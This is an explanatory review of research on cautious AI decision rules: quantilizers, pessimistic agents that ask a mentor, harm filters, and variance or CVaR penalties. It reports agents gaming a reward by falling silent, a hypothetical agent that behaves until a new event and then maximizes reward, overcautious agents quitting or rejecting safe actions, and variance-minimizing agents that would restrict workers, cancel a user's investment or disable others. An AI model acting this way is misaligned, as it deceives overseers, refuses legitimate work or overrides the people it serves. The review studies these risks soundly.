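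In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine this problem for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their argument also applies to quantilizers, because the ceiling limits an action's probability relative to the learned model's estimate, which may be higher than the trusted person's real probability.

An imitation of a person can be very accurate on average and still give some probability to actions the person never takes. If it gives one such action a probability of 0.01 percent, it is still nearly perfect by the usual measures, but a 0.001-quantilizer based on it could take that action 10 percent of the time. The same quantilizer based on the real person would never take it.

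To show that better learning does not solve this, Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator. It starts with every hypothesis about the person that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates on everything it observes. They then compare two kinds of hypothesis:

1. The person behaves carefully at all times.
2. The person behaves carefully until some new event happens, such as the start of the year 2040, and from then on does whatever maximizes the reward.

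Both hypotheses make the same predictions before the event, so data from before it can't separate them. The second takes Δ more bits to write down, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A reinforcement learning agent can wait for the event and then behave like the second hypothesis. Its KL divergence from the imitator is at most about Δ bits in total, however long the agent continues.

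More data helps only by making simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How often a quantilizer acts on the second hypothesis depends heavily on the size of Δ. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives that hypothesis about one millionth as much weight as the first, and a 0.001-quantilizer acts on it at most about 0.1 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ as the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. Even a compact version of that program probably takes hundreds of bits, and at 300 bits no practical quantilizer is likely to act on the second hypothesis. The theorem is more worrying for agents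 whose allowed divergence keeps growing over a long deployment.

Simpler behaviors, such as one in the researchers' experiment, require far fewer bits. The researchers used Mixtral, an open language model, to simulate conversations between a teacher and a student. A reinforcement learning agent wrote the teacher's lines and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited the agent's total KL divergence from the original Mixtral model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

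The agents with the larger divergence budget, 20 nats, learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and the program that judged sentiment scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agents used much of their budget in the first few turns. After that, silence was the predictable continuation and added little divergence. The 10-nat agents moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85 percent of the time and to those of the 20-nat agents 89 percent of the time.

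A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the imitation made this behavior much more likely than it is among people. With the smaller budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with the larger budget they were more frequent in longer conversations.

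The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes reward, so the result does not show that reward-maximizing behavior in general is simple enough to exploit. The KL budgets were also looser than a typical quantilizer's. The KL divergence of a q-quantilizer from its base distribution is at most log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1/22,000.

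Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitation rather than replacing KL divergence. A limit on total variation distance would be worse, because it would let the agent move a small amount of probability to the highest-scoring action even if a perfectly trusted base distribution never took it. Their cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. A quantilizer that used these probabilities, and asked for help the rest of the time, would regain its original ceiling.

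No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. An ensemble of imitations could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the important hypotheses.

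## Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis and asking for help

An agent can be as cautious about its goal or its model of the world as Cohen and colleagues' imitator is about the trusted person. It keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible, scores each action under the hypothesis where that action does worst, and takes the action with the highest score. This resembles ranking actions by lower confidence bounds, but the hypotheses can include possibilities not reflected in any logged data or trained ensemble.

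### The written goal as evidence

People usually write a reward function with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and only for situations like those the designer considered. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The engineer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava.

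The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them. If w is the intended reward and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(k · average w-reward of the behavior that w̃ produces in the test environment),

where k measures how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward. Since the test maps had no lava, rewards that punish lava, ignore it or prize it all lead to the same behavior there. The written reward therefore can't tell the robot which of them the engineer meant.

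Suppose reaching the target adds 10 to the reward and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes 4 steps and crosses one tile of lava, while a long route takes 8 steps and avoids it. The written reward gives lava a value of 0, but −10 and +10 are equally plausible. Under the written reward, the short route scores 6 and the long route scores 2. Averaging over the three possible lava values gives the same scores. But the short route's worst case is −4 and the long route's is 2, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route.

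Worst cases also require a reference point, because only differences between rewards matter. Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 5 under one hypothesis and worse by 1 under another. If action 2 counts as zero under both hypotheses, action 1 has a worst case of −1 and the robot picks action 2. If action 1 counts as zero instead, action 2 has a worst case of −5 and the robot picks action 1. One option is to give the starting position a value of zero under every hypothesis. The robot then tends to stay put when it is very unsure, which helps only if staying put is safe. In the researchers' tests, using typical behavior on the training maps as the reference point worked best, perhaps because the new maps were similar.

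The main experiments used grid maps on which 5 percent of the tiles were lava, and counted how often the robot entered lava. In one version, lava had its own indicator, which the designer had never needed. In another, one sensor gave the reading for a target on lava and a second gave the reading for grass, although the sensors had always agreed during training. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in both versions. It also did well when it received only 50 raw measurements per tile and the designer had fitted the reward directly to them. All methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every tile into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

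*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the cautious step as seeking states whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions. This is close to penalizing disagreement in an ensemble, except that the designer chooses the set of reward functions instead of using only those that training happens to produce. The set still has to include a good approximation of the intended reward.

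The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the strange tile were gold worth 10, the robot would earn 16 by taking the short route, but it would still take the long one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build asking into the agent. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 and is uncertain about how the world works. It has a mentor, such as a person, who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step:

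1. The agent ranks its world models by their current probability and keeps the top ones until their total exceeds β, the pessimism parameter.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case return among the models it has kept. Call that return Y.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and computes the return X that this mentor would get in this world.
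4. If X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

If five models have probabilities of 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 percent, an agent with β = 0.9 plans for the worst of the top three, and one with β = 0.98 for the worst of the top four.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, such as the release of a toxic gas, the proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Data from before the event can't distinguish this zero-reward model from the true one, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. The true model's probability has at most a 1 percent chance of ever dropping to a hundredth of its starting value. With β close enough to 1, the agent therefore very probably keeps the zero-reward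 model among those it considers. Any plan that triggers the event immediately then has a worst-case return of 0, so the agent chooses another plan or, if every plan is that bad, hands control to the mentor.

A learned imitation was unsafe as a base distribution because of hypotheses that fit all past data but whose predictions change after a new event. Here those hypotheses protect the agent, because it plans for the worst of them. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, because the theorem covers any event that a program can detect within the time and memory limits that define the agent's world models.

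The chance that the agent itself ever causes a given event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w_E,

where w_E is the prior probability of the zero-reward model. This can demand extreme pessimism. With β = 0.99, the bound says nothing unless w_E is above 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which can raise the probability of the true model, but the zero-reward model's share relative to it doesn't change. If each additional bit of description halves a model's prior probability and the event takes 20 bits to describe, that share is about one in a million. Keeping the risk below 1 percent then requires β = 0.99999999, even if the agent has practically identified the true world.

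A proof shows that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The proof does not bound how long either takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin each time to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time at any level of pessimism.

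They argue informally that a 99 percent pessimistic agent would outperform many people, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99 percent certain. That may be true, but the safety theorem usually requires far more pessimism, and the argument is weaker for an agent that acts only on patterns it is 99.999999 percent sure of.

The results also assume that the true world and the mentor's real policy are both among the agent's models. The mentor must be safe, because the theorem limits only what the agent does on its own. A set of models broad enough to make the first assumption plausible is far too large to compute with.

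### Rejecting actions whose harm might be too likely

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use plausible theories as a filter on another system's actions. They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, although nobody knows which one. Suppose five theories make these predictions about one proposed action:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted chance of harm |
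|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 25% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 30% |
| D | 4% | 5% |
| E | 1% | 90% |

The average prediction is 5.2 percent, so a filter that rejects actions when the average is above 10 percent would allow this one. But if C is right, the action is much too dangerous. The researchers' filter keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. It rejects an action if any theory it keeps predicts too much harm. With α = 0.1, it keeps A, B and C and rejects the action, but with α = 0.5, it keeps only A and allows the action.

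They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept, for any action. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler bound eventually holds, using only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which here is C. The proof doesn't establish how much data is needed before this simpler bound holds.

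The filter could also help prevent tampering with records of harm. As long as the records are accurate, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions. If α is small enough, the filter very probably keeps both theories, so it can reject a first attempt to falsify the records if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

One experiment tested the filter on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden pattern of ten bits determined each arm's average payoff, so there were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. A payoff above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. The agent played for up to 25 rounds and sought high payoffs, so its goal conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games, filters with α near 0 rejected almost all actions, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With α near 1, the filter rejected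 few actions and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values of α, the filter did about as well as one that used the average prediction.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives 95 percent assurance only if α is below about 1 in 20,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only at low values of α, where the filter rejects nearly every action. At large α, the filter usually underestimated the danger of actions whose true chance of harm was 50 percent.

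In a real system, a neural network would have to estimate these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the estimates. The optimizer's curse would then apply to predicted harm.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a list of theories about the world. It faces a long series of situations, in each of which a wrong action could cause irreparable harm. It can ask a mentor what to do, but gets no other feedback. The researchers want both the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's and the share of situations in which it asks for help to approach zero as the series gets longer.

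In general this is impossible. Suppose a million decisions are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, and learning one safe action doesn't help the agent identify the others. If the agent can ask the mentor only 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 90 percent of the situations. In the researchers' construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only about 1 in 40,000. But with nearly half a million wrong guesses, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000, even though the mentor never causes one.

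The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The researchers also assume that the mentor's answer in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, with an added risk of at most L times the distance between the two. Their algorithm combines two parts:

1. It maintains a weight for each candidate policy, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently. A policy drawn according to these weights usually proposes the next action.
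2. Before taking that action, it looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor gave the same answer. If even that one is too different, it asks.

The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check keeps each mistake cheap.

An agent with a job to do must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that a similar algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when actions have permanent effects. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and makes all the decisions, so an agent that fell into a permanent trap on its first step would do badly. Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem makes the comparison from the agent's current position, so the fall would not count against the agent.

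The main drawback is the number of questions the agent may need to ask. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and over 500,000 when n = 10. With n = 10, the limit would not fall to 1 percent of steps until T reached 10⁴⁴. The researchers expect that giving the agent an initial dataset could considerably reduce the number of questions.

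The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem in machine learning. In the commuter's app, the records for the morning after the bridge collapsed look like those for any other morning, so an agent that relied on them would not ask for help.

### Language model agents that stop or escalate

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested a much simpler version of this idea, roughly a worst-case rule in plain English. They told language model agents to quit a task if every available action might have bad consequences or if they lacked the information to proceed safely, and to continue if some action was definitely safe or if they could safely learn more.

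The researchers ran 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. Each request was harmless but left out something important. In one, the user asked an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Results for four of the models, without and with the full instructions, were:

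| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The loss in helpfulness was small, but it would probably be larger in ordinary work. The tasks were designed to go wrong, so quitting was often the right choice, and most models were not very helpful to begin with. An agent that quit every task immediately would also get a perfect safety score, because the score counts only risky actions. The experiment therefore shows that many models will stop when told to, but not how often they would abandon safe tasks.

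*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) applies the worst-case rule more literally to agents that manage databases and other computer infrastructure. The system keeps a list of possible faults and removes one only when enough independent sources of monitoring data contradict it. It allows a change only if the change is safe under every fault still on the list. Otherwise, it runs read-only checks to shorten the list, or escalates. This does not protect against faults that were never on the list.

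### Whether every action looks dangerous

The main objection to worst-case rules is that an agent with enough theories predicting disaster would never act. Anyone can invent a theory in which a given action leads to disaster, and past data may not refute it if nobody has tried the action. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

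Having the agent consider only plausible theories helps less than it seems to, because many implausible theories can add up. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that the world is safe. The remaining 1 percent is divided equally among 10,000 theories, so each has a probability of one in a million, and each says that a different kind of action is disastrous. With β = 0.98, the agent ignores them all. With β = 0.999, it keeps about 9,000 of them and so avoids about 9,000 kinds of action. An agent that averaged over the theories would avoid an action only if the possible disaster were at least about a million times as bad as the action's benefit was good. No value of β reproduces that judgment, because the worst-case rule treats each theory as either fully relevant or irrelevant.

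A better reply is that the mentor can refute these theories. For example, under one theory, all reward stops at step 1,000 whatever the agent does. At that step, every plan has a worst-case return of 0, so the agent hands over control. The mentor acts and reward arrives as usual, which refutes the theory. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent hands over control for this reason only a finite number of times. The slot-machine filter had no mentor, so a rejected action produced no data that could reverse the rejection. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a possible solution.

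In the example with 10,000 theories, however, the mentor would have to demonstrate about 9,000 kinds of action. After that, the remaining theories would have a combined probability below 0.1 percent, and the agent would treat the last roughly 1,000 kinds as safe without having seen them. The mentor also shows the agent only actions that the mentor is willing to take. If no doctor ever prescribes a certain drug, an agent that learns from doctors may avoid it forever, whether it would poison the patient or cure them. The theorem about unprecedented events applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones.

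Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem of invented theories by having the agent check only whether a situation resembles one the mentor has handled. But the agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger. If every small difference counts as important under that measure, the agent will ask the mentor about everything.

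## When penalizing outcome variance picks the worse action

Worst-case rules are meant for situations where the odds are unknown. A designer may also want an AI to avoid actions whose results vary widely even when the odds are fully known, like the commuter's station road, which takes either 20 or 40 minutes. Three scores are commonly used for this. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Its results have a mean of 7, a variance of 81 and a standard deviation of 9.

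| Score | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | mean − λ·variance | −1.1 with λ = 0.1 |
| Standard-deviation penalty | mean − λ·standard deviation | 2.5 with λ = 0.5 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | average of the worst fraction α of results | −5 with α = 0.2 |

Among the worst 20 percent of results, half are losses of 20 and half are gains of 10, so the average is −5. For an agent that takes many steps, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) interprets CVaR as the average return over the worst fraction α of complete runs.

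More data reduces a penalty on uncertainty about an action's expected outcome, but not a penalty on the variance of its outcomes. A machine that always pays the same amount has no outcome variance, even if nobody has tried it and the amount is unknown.

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) notes that CVaR concerns the tail of the distribution while variance concerns the overall spread, and that manufacturers often prefer variance because it corresponds to the variability of a process. For example, a bolt that is too wide is as useless as one that is too narrow. In most tasks, however, a better-than-average result is not a problem, so there is no reason to penalize it.

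### Rejecting an option that can never do worse

Suppose action A always yields a reward of 0, and action B yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. B never does worse than A. B's mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so with λ = 0.3 the variance penalty reduces its score to 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5. A scores 0, so the rule selects A.

The rule rejects B because its prize is large. If the prize were 5, B would score about 0.6 and the rule would accept it. Changing the units can also reverse the decision. If the designer counts in tens, the prize becomes 1, B scores 0.425 and the rule accepts it. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* that multiplying all rewards by c multiplies the mean by c but the variance by c², and that this can change which policy is best.

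A standard-deviation penalty doesn't depend on the units, but it can also reject an option that never does worse than the alternative. A 1 percent chance of winning 10, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of almost 1, so any λ above about 0.1 makes its score negative and ranks it below a guaranteed 0.

CVaR avoids this failure. If B never does worse than A, then B's worst 10 percent of results average at least as much as A's. In the example, both averages are 0, so the two actions tie. A designer can break the tie by using a weighted average of mean and CVaR to rank actions. This is the same as subtracting λ·(mean − CVaR) from the mean, with λ between 0 and 1. If λ is above 1, the weight on the mean becomes negative and the score can again favor the worse action.

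Penalizing only bad deviations may also fix the problem, depending on where the designer measures them from. Semi-variance counts only results below the mean. B's semi-variance is 12.5, so with λ = 0.5 its score is still negative, at −1.25. The chance of winning 10 raises B's mean to 5, so a result of 0 counts as a shortfall. If the designer instead measures shortfalls from a fixed level, such as the 0 that A pays, B has none and scores 5.

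*Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the smallest correction to the mean-variance score that stops an added gain from lowering it. The corrected score is the highest mean-variance score the agent could get if it could throw away part of any prize. With λ = 0.3, the agent would keep 3.3 of the 10, which raises B's score from −2.5 to 0.83. Increasing the prize beyond 3.3 doesn't raise the score, so prizes of 10 and 1,000 score the same.

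The dominance failure also affects the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues applied to ensembles of reward models. If one reward model scores an answer 0 and another scores it 10, while both score a second answer 0, the same arithmetic selects the second answer, although neither model scores it higher than the first.

### Training agents to avoid bad runs

Luo and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents with nine measures of spread. Variance-based measures made training unstable, because squaring the returns makes the updates sensitive to how large the returns are. CVaR deviation (the gap between the mean and the CVaR) and Gini deviation (half the average distance between two independent returns) more consistently produced high returns and cautious behavior.

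With α = 0.05, an ordinary CVaR algorithm learns from only the worst five of every 100 runs. It discards the best runs, a problem that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls "blindness to success". *Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every run but capping its return, and proves that this is equivalent to optimizing CVaR if the cap is set correctly.

Some designers keep reward and damage separate and limit the damage. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2025) explains why a limit on average damage can be too weak. If the limit is 1, a robot that does no damage in 90 percent of runs and 10 units in the rest meets the limit on average but exceeds it in one run out of ten. The paper's method instead requires damage to stay below the limit in, for example, 95 percent of runs. In simulations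 where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the method met this requirement and earned more reward than the alternatives tested. But such a requirement ignores how bad the remaining 5 percent of runs are. A 4 percent chance of a million units of damage would satisfy it but violate a limit on the CVaR of damage.

### One bet or a hundred

A bet wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise. An agent can decline, for a sure 0, or accept. Separately, it can commit to 100 independent bets of this kind:

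| | One bet | 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 20 |
| Variance | 0.96 | 96 |
| Standard deviation | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −0.78 | 10.2 |
| Mean − 0.3 × variance | −0.09 | −8.8 |
| Average of the worst 10 percent | −1 | about 3 |

Under the standard-deviation penalty, an agent rejects the single bet but accepts the commitment. If it applies the penalty to each bet separately, it declines all 100 and gives up an expected gain of 20, although taking them all would carry less than a 2 percent chance of losing money overall. CVaR produces the same reversal. The variance penalty leads to the same decision for one bet as for 100, because the means and variances of independent bets both add up. The agent accepts in both cases if λ is below about 0.21 and rejects in both if λ is higher. Constant absolute risk aversion, a standard model of caution about money, also leads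 to the same decision for one bet as for 100.

Consistency is not always an advantage. With λ = 0.3, an AI using the variance penalty turns down the 100 bets even though the chance of a loss is tiny. Judging the whole policy instead of each action fixes the other two scores.

Judging the whole policy makes sense only if the gains and losses fall on the same party. If each bet is a treatment for a different patient, the total can be +20 even though the treatment made about 40 people worse off. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma examines this problem for machines that impose risks on people, such as self-driving cars. A designer can consider one passenger's trip or the combined results of the whole fleet, and the two approaches may lead to different driving rules.

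The bets also have to be independent. If copies of one AI system place all 100 bets and all win or lose together, the standard deviation is 98 instead of 9.8, and the standard-deviation penalty rejects the commitment too. The variance penalty is no longer consistent, because the total variance is now 10,000 times that of a single bet. With λ = 0.1, it accepts each bet separately but gives all 100 together a score of about −940.

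Another complication of judging whole runs by CVaR is that the best policy generally depends on what has happened earlier in the run, as *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes. Suppose the worst 10 percent of an agent's runs all end below 0, and the agent has already earned 50 in the current run. On its last step, it can take a sure 1 or an even chance of losing 40 or gaining 30. It finishes above 0 either way, so both options give the same CVaR, although the gamble loses 5 on average. Giving the mean some weight also fixes this.

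### Harm that is certain

An action that always does the same damage has no outcome variance. Suppose one action always does 4 units of damage, while another does none 90 percent of the time and 10 units otherwise. The second does only 1 unit on average, with a variance of 9. Under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, the first action scores −4 and the second −5.5, so the AI selects the first. It would also select the first using CVaR at α = 0.1, since the worst tenth of the second action's results average −10. That choice can be right if 10 units would be ruinous, but not if the damage adds up over many cases.

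Penalizing the score's variance cannot account for damage that the score leaves out. Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) argue in *An Unethical Optimization Principle* that an AI that maximizes risk-adjusted return is disproportionately likely to choose an unethical strategy unless its objective sufficiently accounts for the risk of doing so. For example, suppose 1 percent of strategies are unethical and these score one standard deviation higher on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 strategies is then unethical about 15 percent of the time, and the highest-scoring of a million is unethical nearly half the time.

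The fix is to estimate harm separately, because the distribution of outcomes may not contain the necessary information. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent survival rate, so any score based on survival alone is the same for both. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10 percent of everyone treated, would have lived without it, whereas treatment 1 kills nobody.

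Richens and colleagues define harm as the amount by which a person would have been better off under a default action, counting only the cases where the default would have been better. Their agent maximizes

expected value − λ·expected harm.

With survival worth 1 and λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The researchers also applied the rule to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomized trials, with taking no drug as the default. A dose slightly below the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

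*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of decisions by penalizing the fraction of people an action harms. In its example, four patients receive surgery or medication at each of two steps. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half the cases. Using medication at the second step lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate from one half to one quarter.

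Outside an invented example, nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under both treatments. If outcomes are normally distributed, the method estimates the harm rate as

Φ((r′ − r)/σ), where σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r and s are the mean and standard deviation under the action, and r′ and s′ are those under the reference treatment. The correlation ρ measures how strongly doing well under one goes with doing well under the other for the same patient, so we can't estimate it from data in which different patients receive each treatment. If the action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the estimated harm rate is 24 percent with ρ = 0 and 1 percent with ρ = 0.9. The researchers recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

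### When the default action is harmful

Penalties on spread favor doing nothing if the results of doing nothing are predictable. Suppose an untreated patient will certainly lose 10 units of health. A treatment prevents the loss 90 percent of the time but otherwise causes a loss of 50 units, so the average loss is 5. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the treatment scores −27.5 and withholding it scores −10. CVaR with α = 0.1 also favors withholding, which scores −10, over treatment, which scores −50.

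A harm penalty can lead to the same mistake if the default is no treatment. One patient in ten ends up 40 units worse off with the treatment than without it, so its expected harm is 4, and the AI rejects it if λ is above 1.25. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing the default to suit the question, such as a placebo for judging a medicine or standard clinical practice for judging negligence. If the default is standard practice, withholding an effective treatment counts as harm.

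Medical benchmarks suggest that omissions matter in practice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had 29 physicians judge possible actions in clinical cases, with doing nothing as a comparison. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), AI recommendations in that benchmark could cause severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six language models tested scored higher on average for harm by omission than for harm by action. None of these benchmarks tested variance penalties, but a rule that makes such models more reluctant to act could lead to more harmful omissions.

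When standard practice is bad, penalizing uncertainty tends to preserve it. Suppose hospital records cover 10,000 patients on an old drug with an average benefit of 1 and 20 patients on a new drug with an average benefit of 3, and individual results have a standard deviation of 5. An AI that subtracts two standard errors from each average would score the old drug at 0.9 and the new one at about 0.8, so it would keep the old drug. Sixty more patients with similar results on the new drug would raise its score to 1.9 and reverse the decision.

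### Reducing variance by taking control

An agent can also lower its variance penalty by removing risks that it didn't create. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, make a trade that adds a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. With λ = 0.004, the variance penalty gives these scores:

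| Action | Mean return | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $100 | $100 | 60 |
| Multiply it by 1.25, the best multiple | $125 | $125 | 62.5 |
| Add a certain $10 | $110 | $100 | 70 |
| Cancel it | $80 | $0 | 80 |

The assistant cancels the investment. At lower values of λ it multiplies the investment instead, and no value makes it choose the certain $10. The penalty applies equally to market risk that Alice chose for herself and to risk that the assistant adds.

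The same incentive could lead an AI to restrict people. Suppose a factory makes 100 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, partly because workers can strike and suppliers can change their terms. If the AI running the factory prevented both, output would average 95 with a standard deviation of 2. An agent that maximizes the average has no reason to do this. But under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1, doing it raises the score from 90 to 94.6. CVaR creates the same incentive, since the average of the worst 5 percent of days rises from about 79 to 91 if output is normally distributed.

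The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* makes this argument about an AI with a modest goal, producing exactly v = 15 widgets. If the AI's utility is −(v − 15)², its expected utility is

−variance of v − (mean of v − 15)².

Ordinary work can bring the second term to zero. The first term gives the AI a reason to build spare capacity, control its supply chain and remove people who might interfere, since these actions help shrink it. The post adds that this incentive doesn't depend on the square, since any utility that peaks at a target penalizes spread around it.

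Researchers have observed a related behavior in simple simulations. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching states similar to those they had already seen. Without any other reward, the agents learned to clear rows in Tetris, shoot enemies in Doom and escape from pursuers in a maze. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), similar agents learned to press a switch that stopped lights from changing color, while an agent that sought novelty never did.

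An agent of this kind can also avoid surprise by hiding. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) placed agents in a world with an empty room and a room of moving particles. Agents that tried to make their own observations predictable often hid in the empty room. When the researchers instead rewarded agents for keeping their beliefs about the whole world stable, including the parts out of view, the agents sought out the particles and froze them. In a second world, they froze a bouncing box or trapped it against a wall, and in a third, they shot monsters. The researchers warn that such agents might learn to disable other robots, or to trap or destroy living things, unless cooperating with them reduced uncertainty more.

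The experiments show the mechanism but not the full danger. Predictability was the agents' main or only goal, not a penalty added to useful work, and the designers had given them actions such as freezing and shooting. None of the agents restricted real people. However, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) proposes rewarding a controller of office energy prices for keeping workers' daily energy use stable. It presents this as a benefit, on the grounds that people prefer a stable system.

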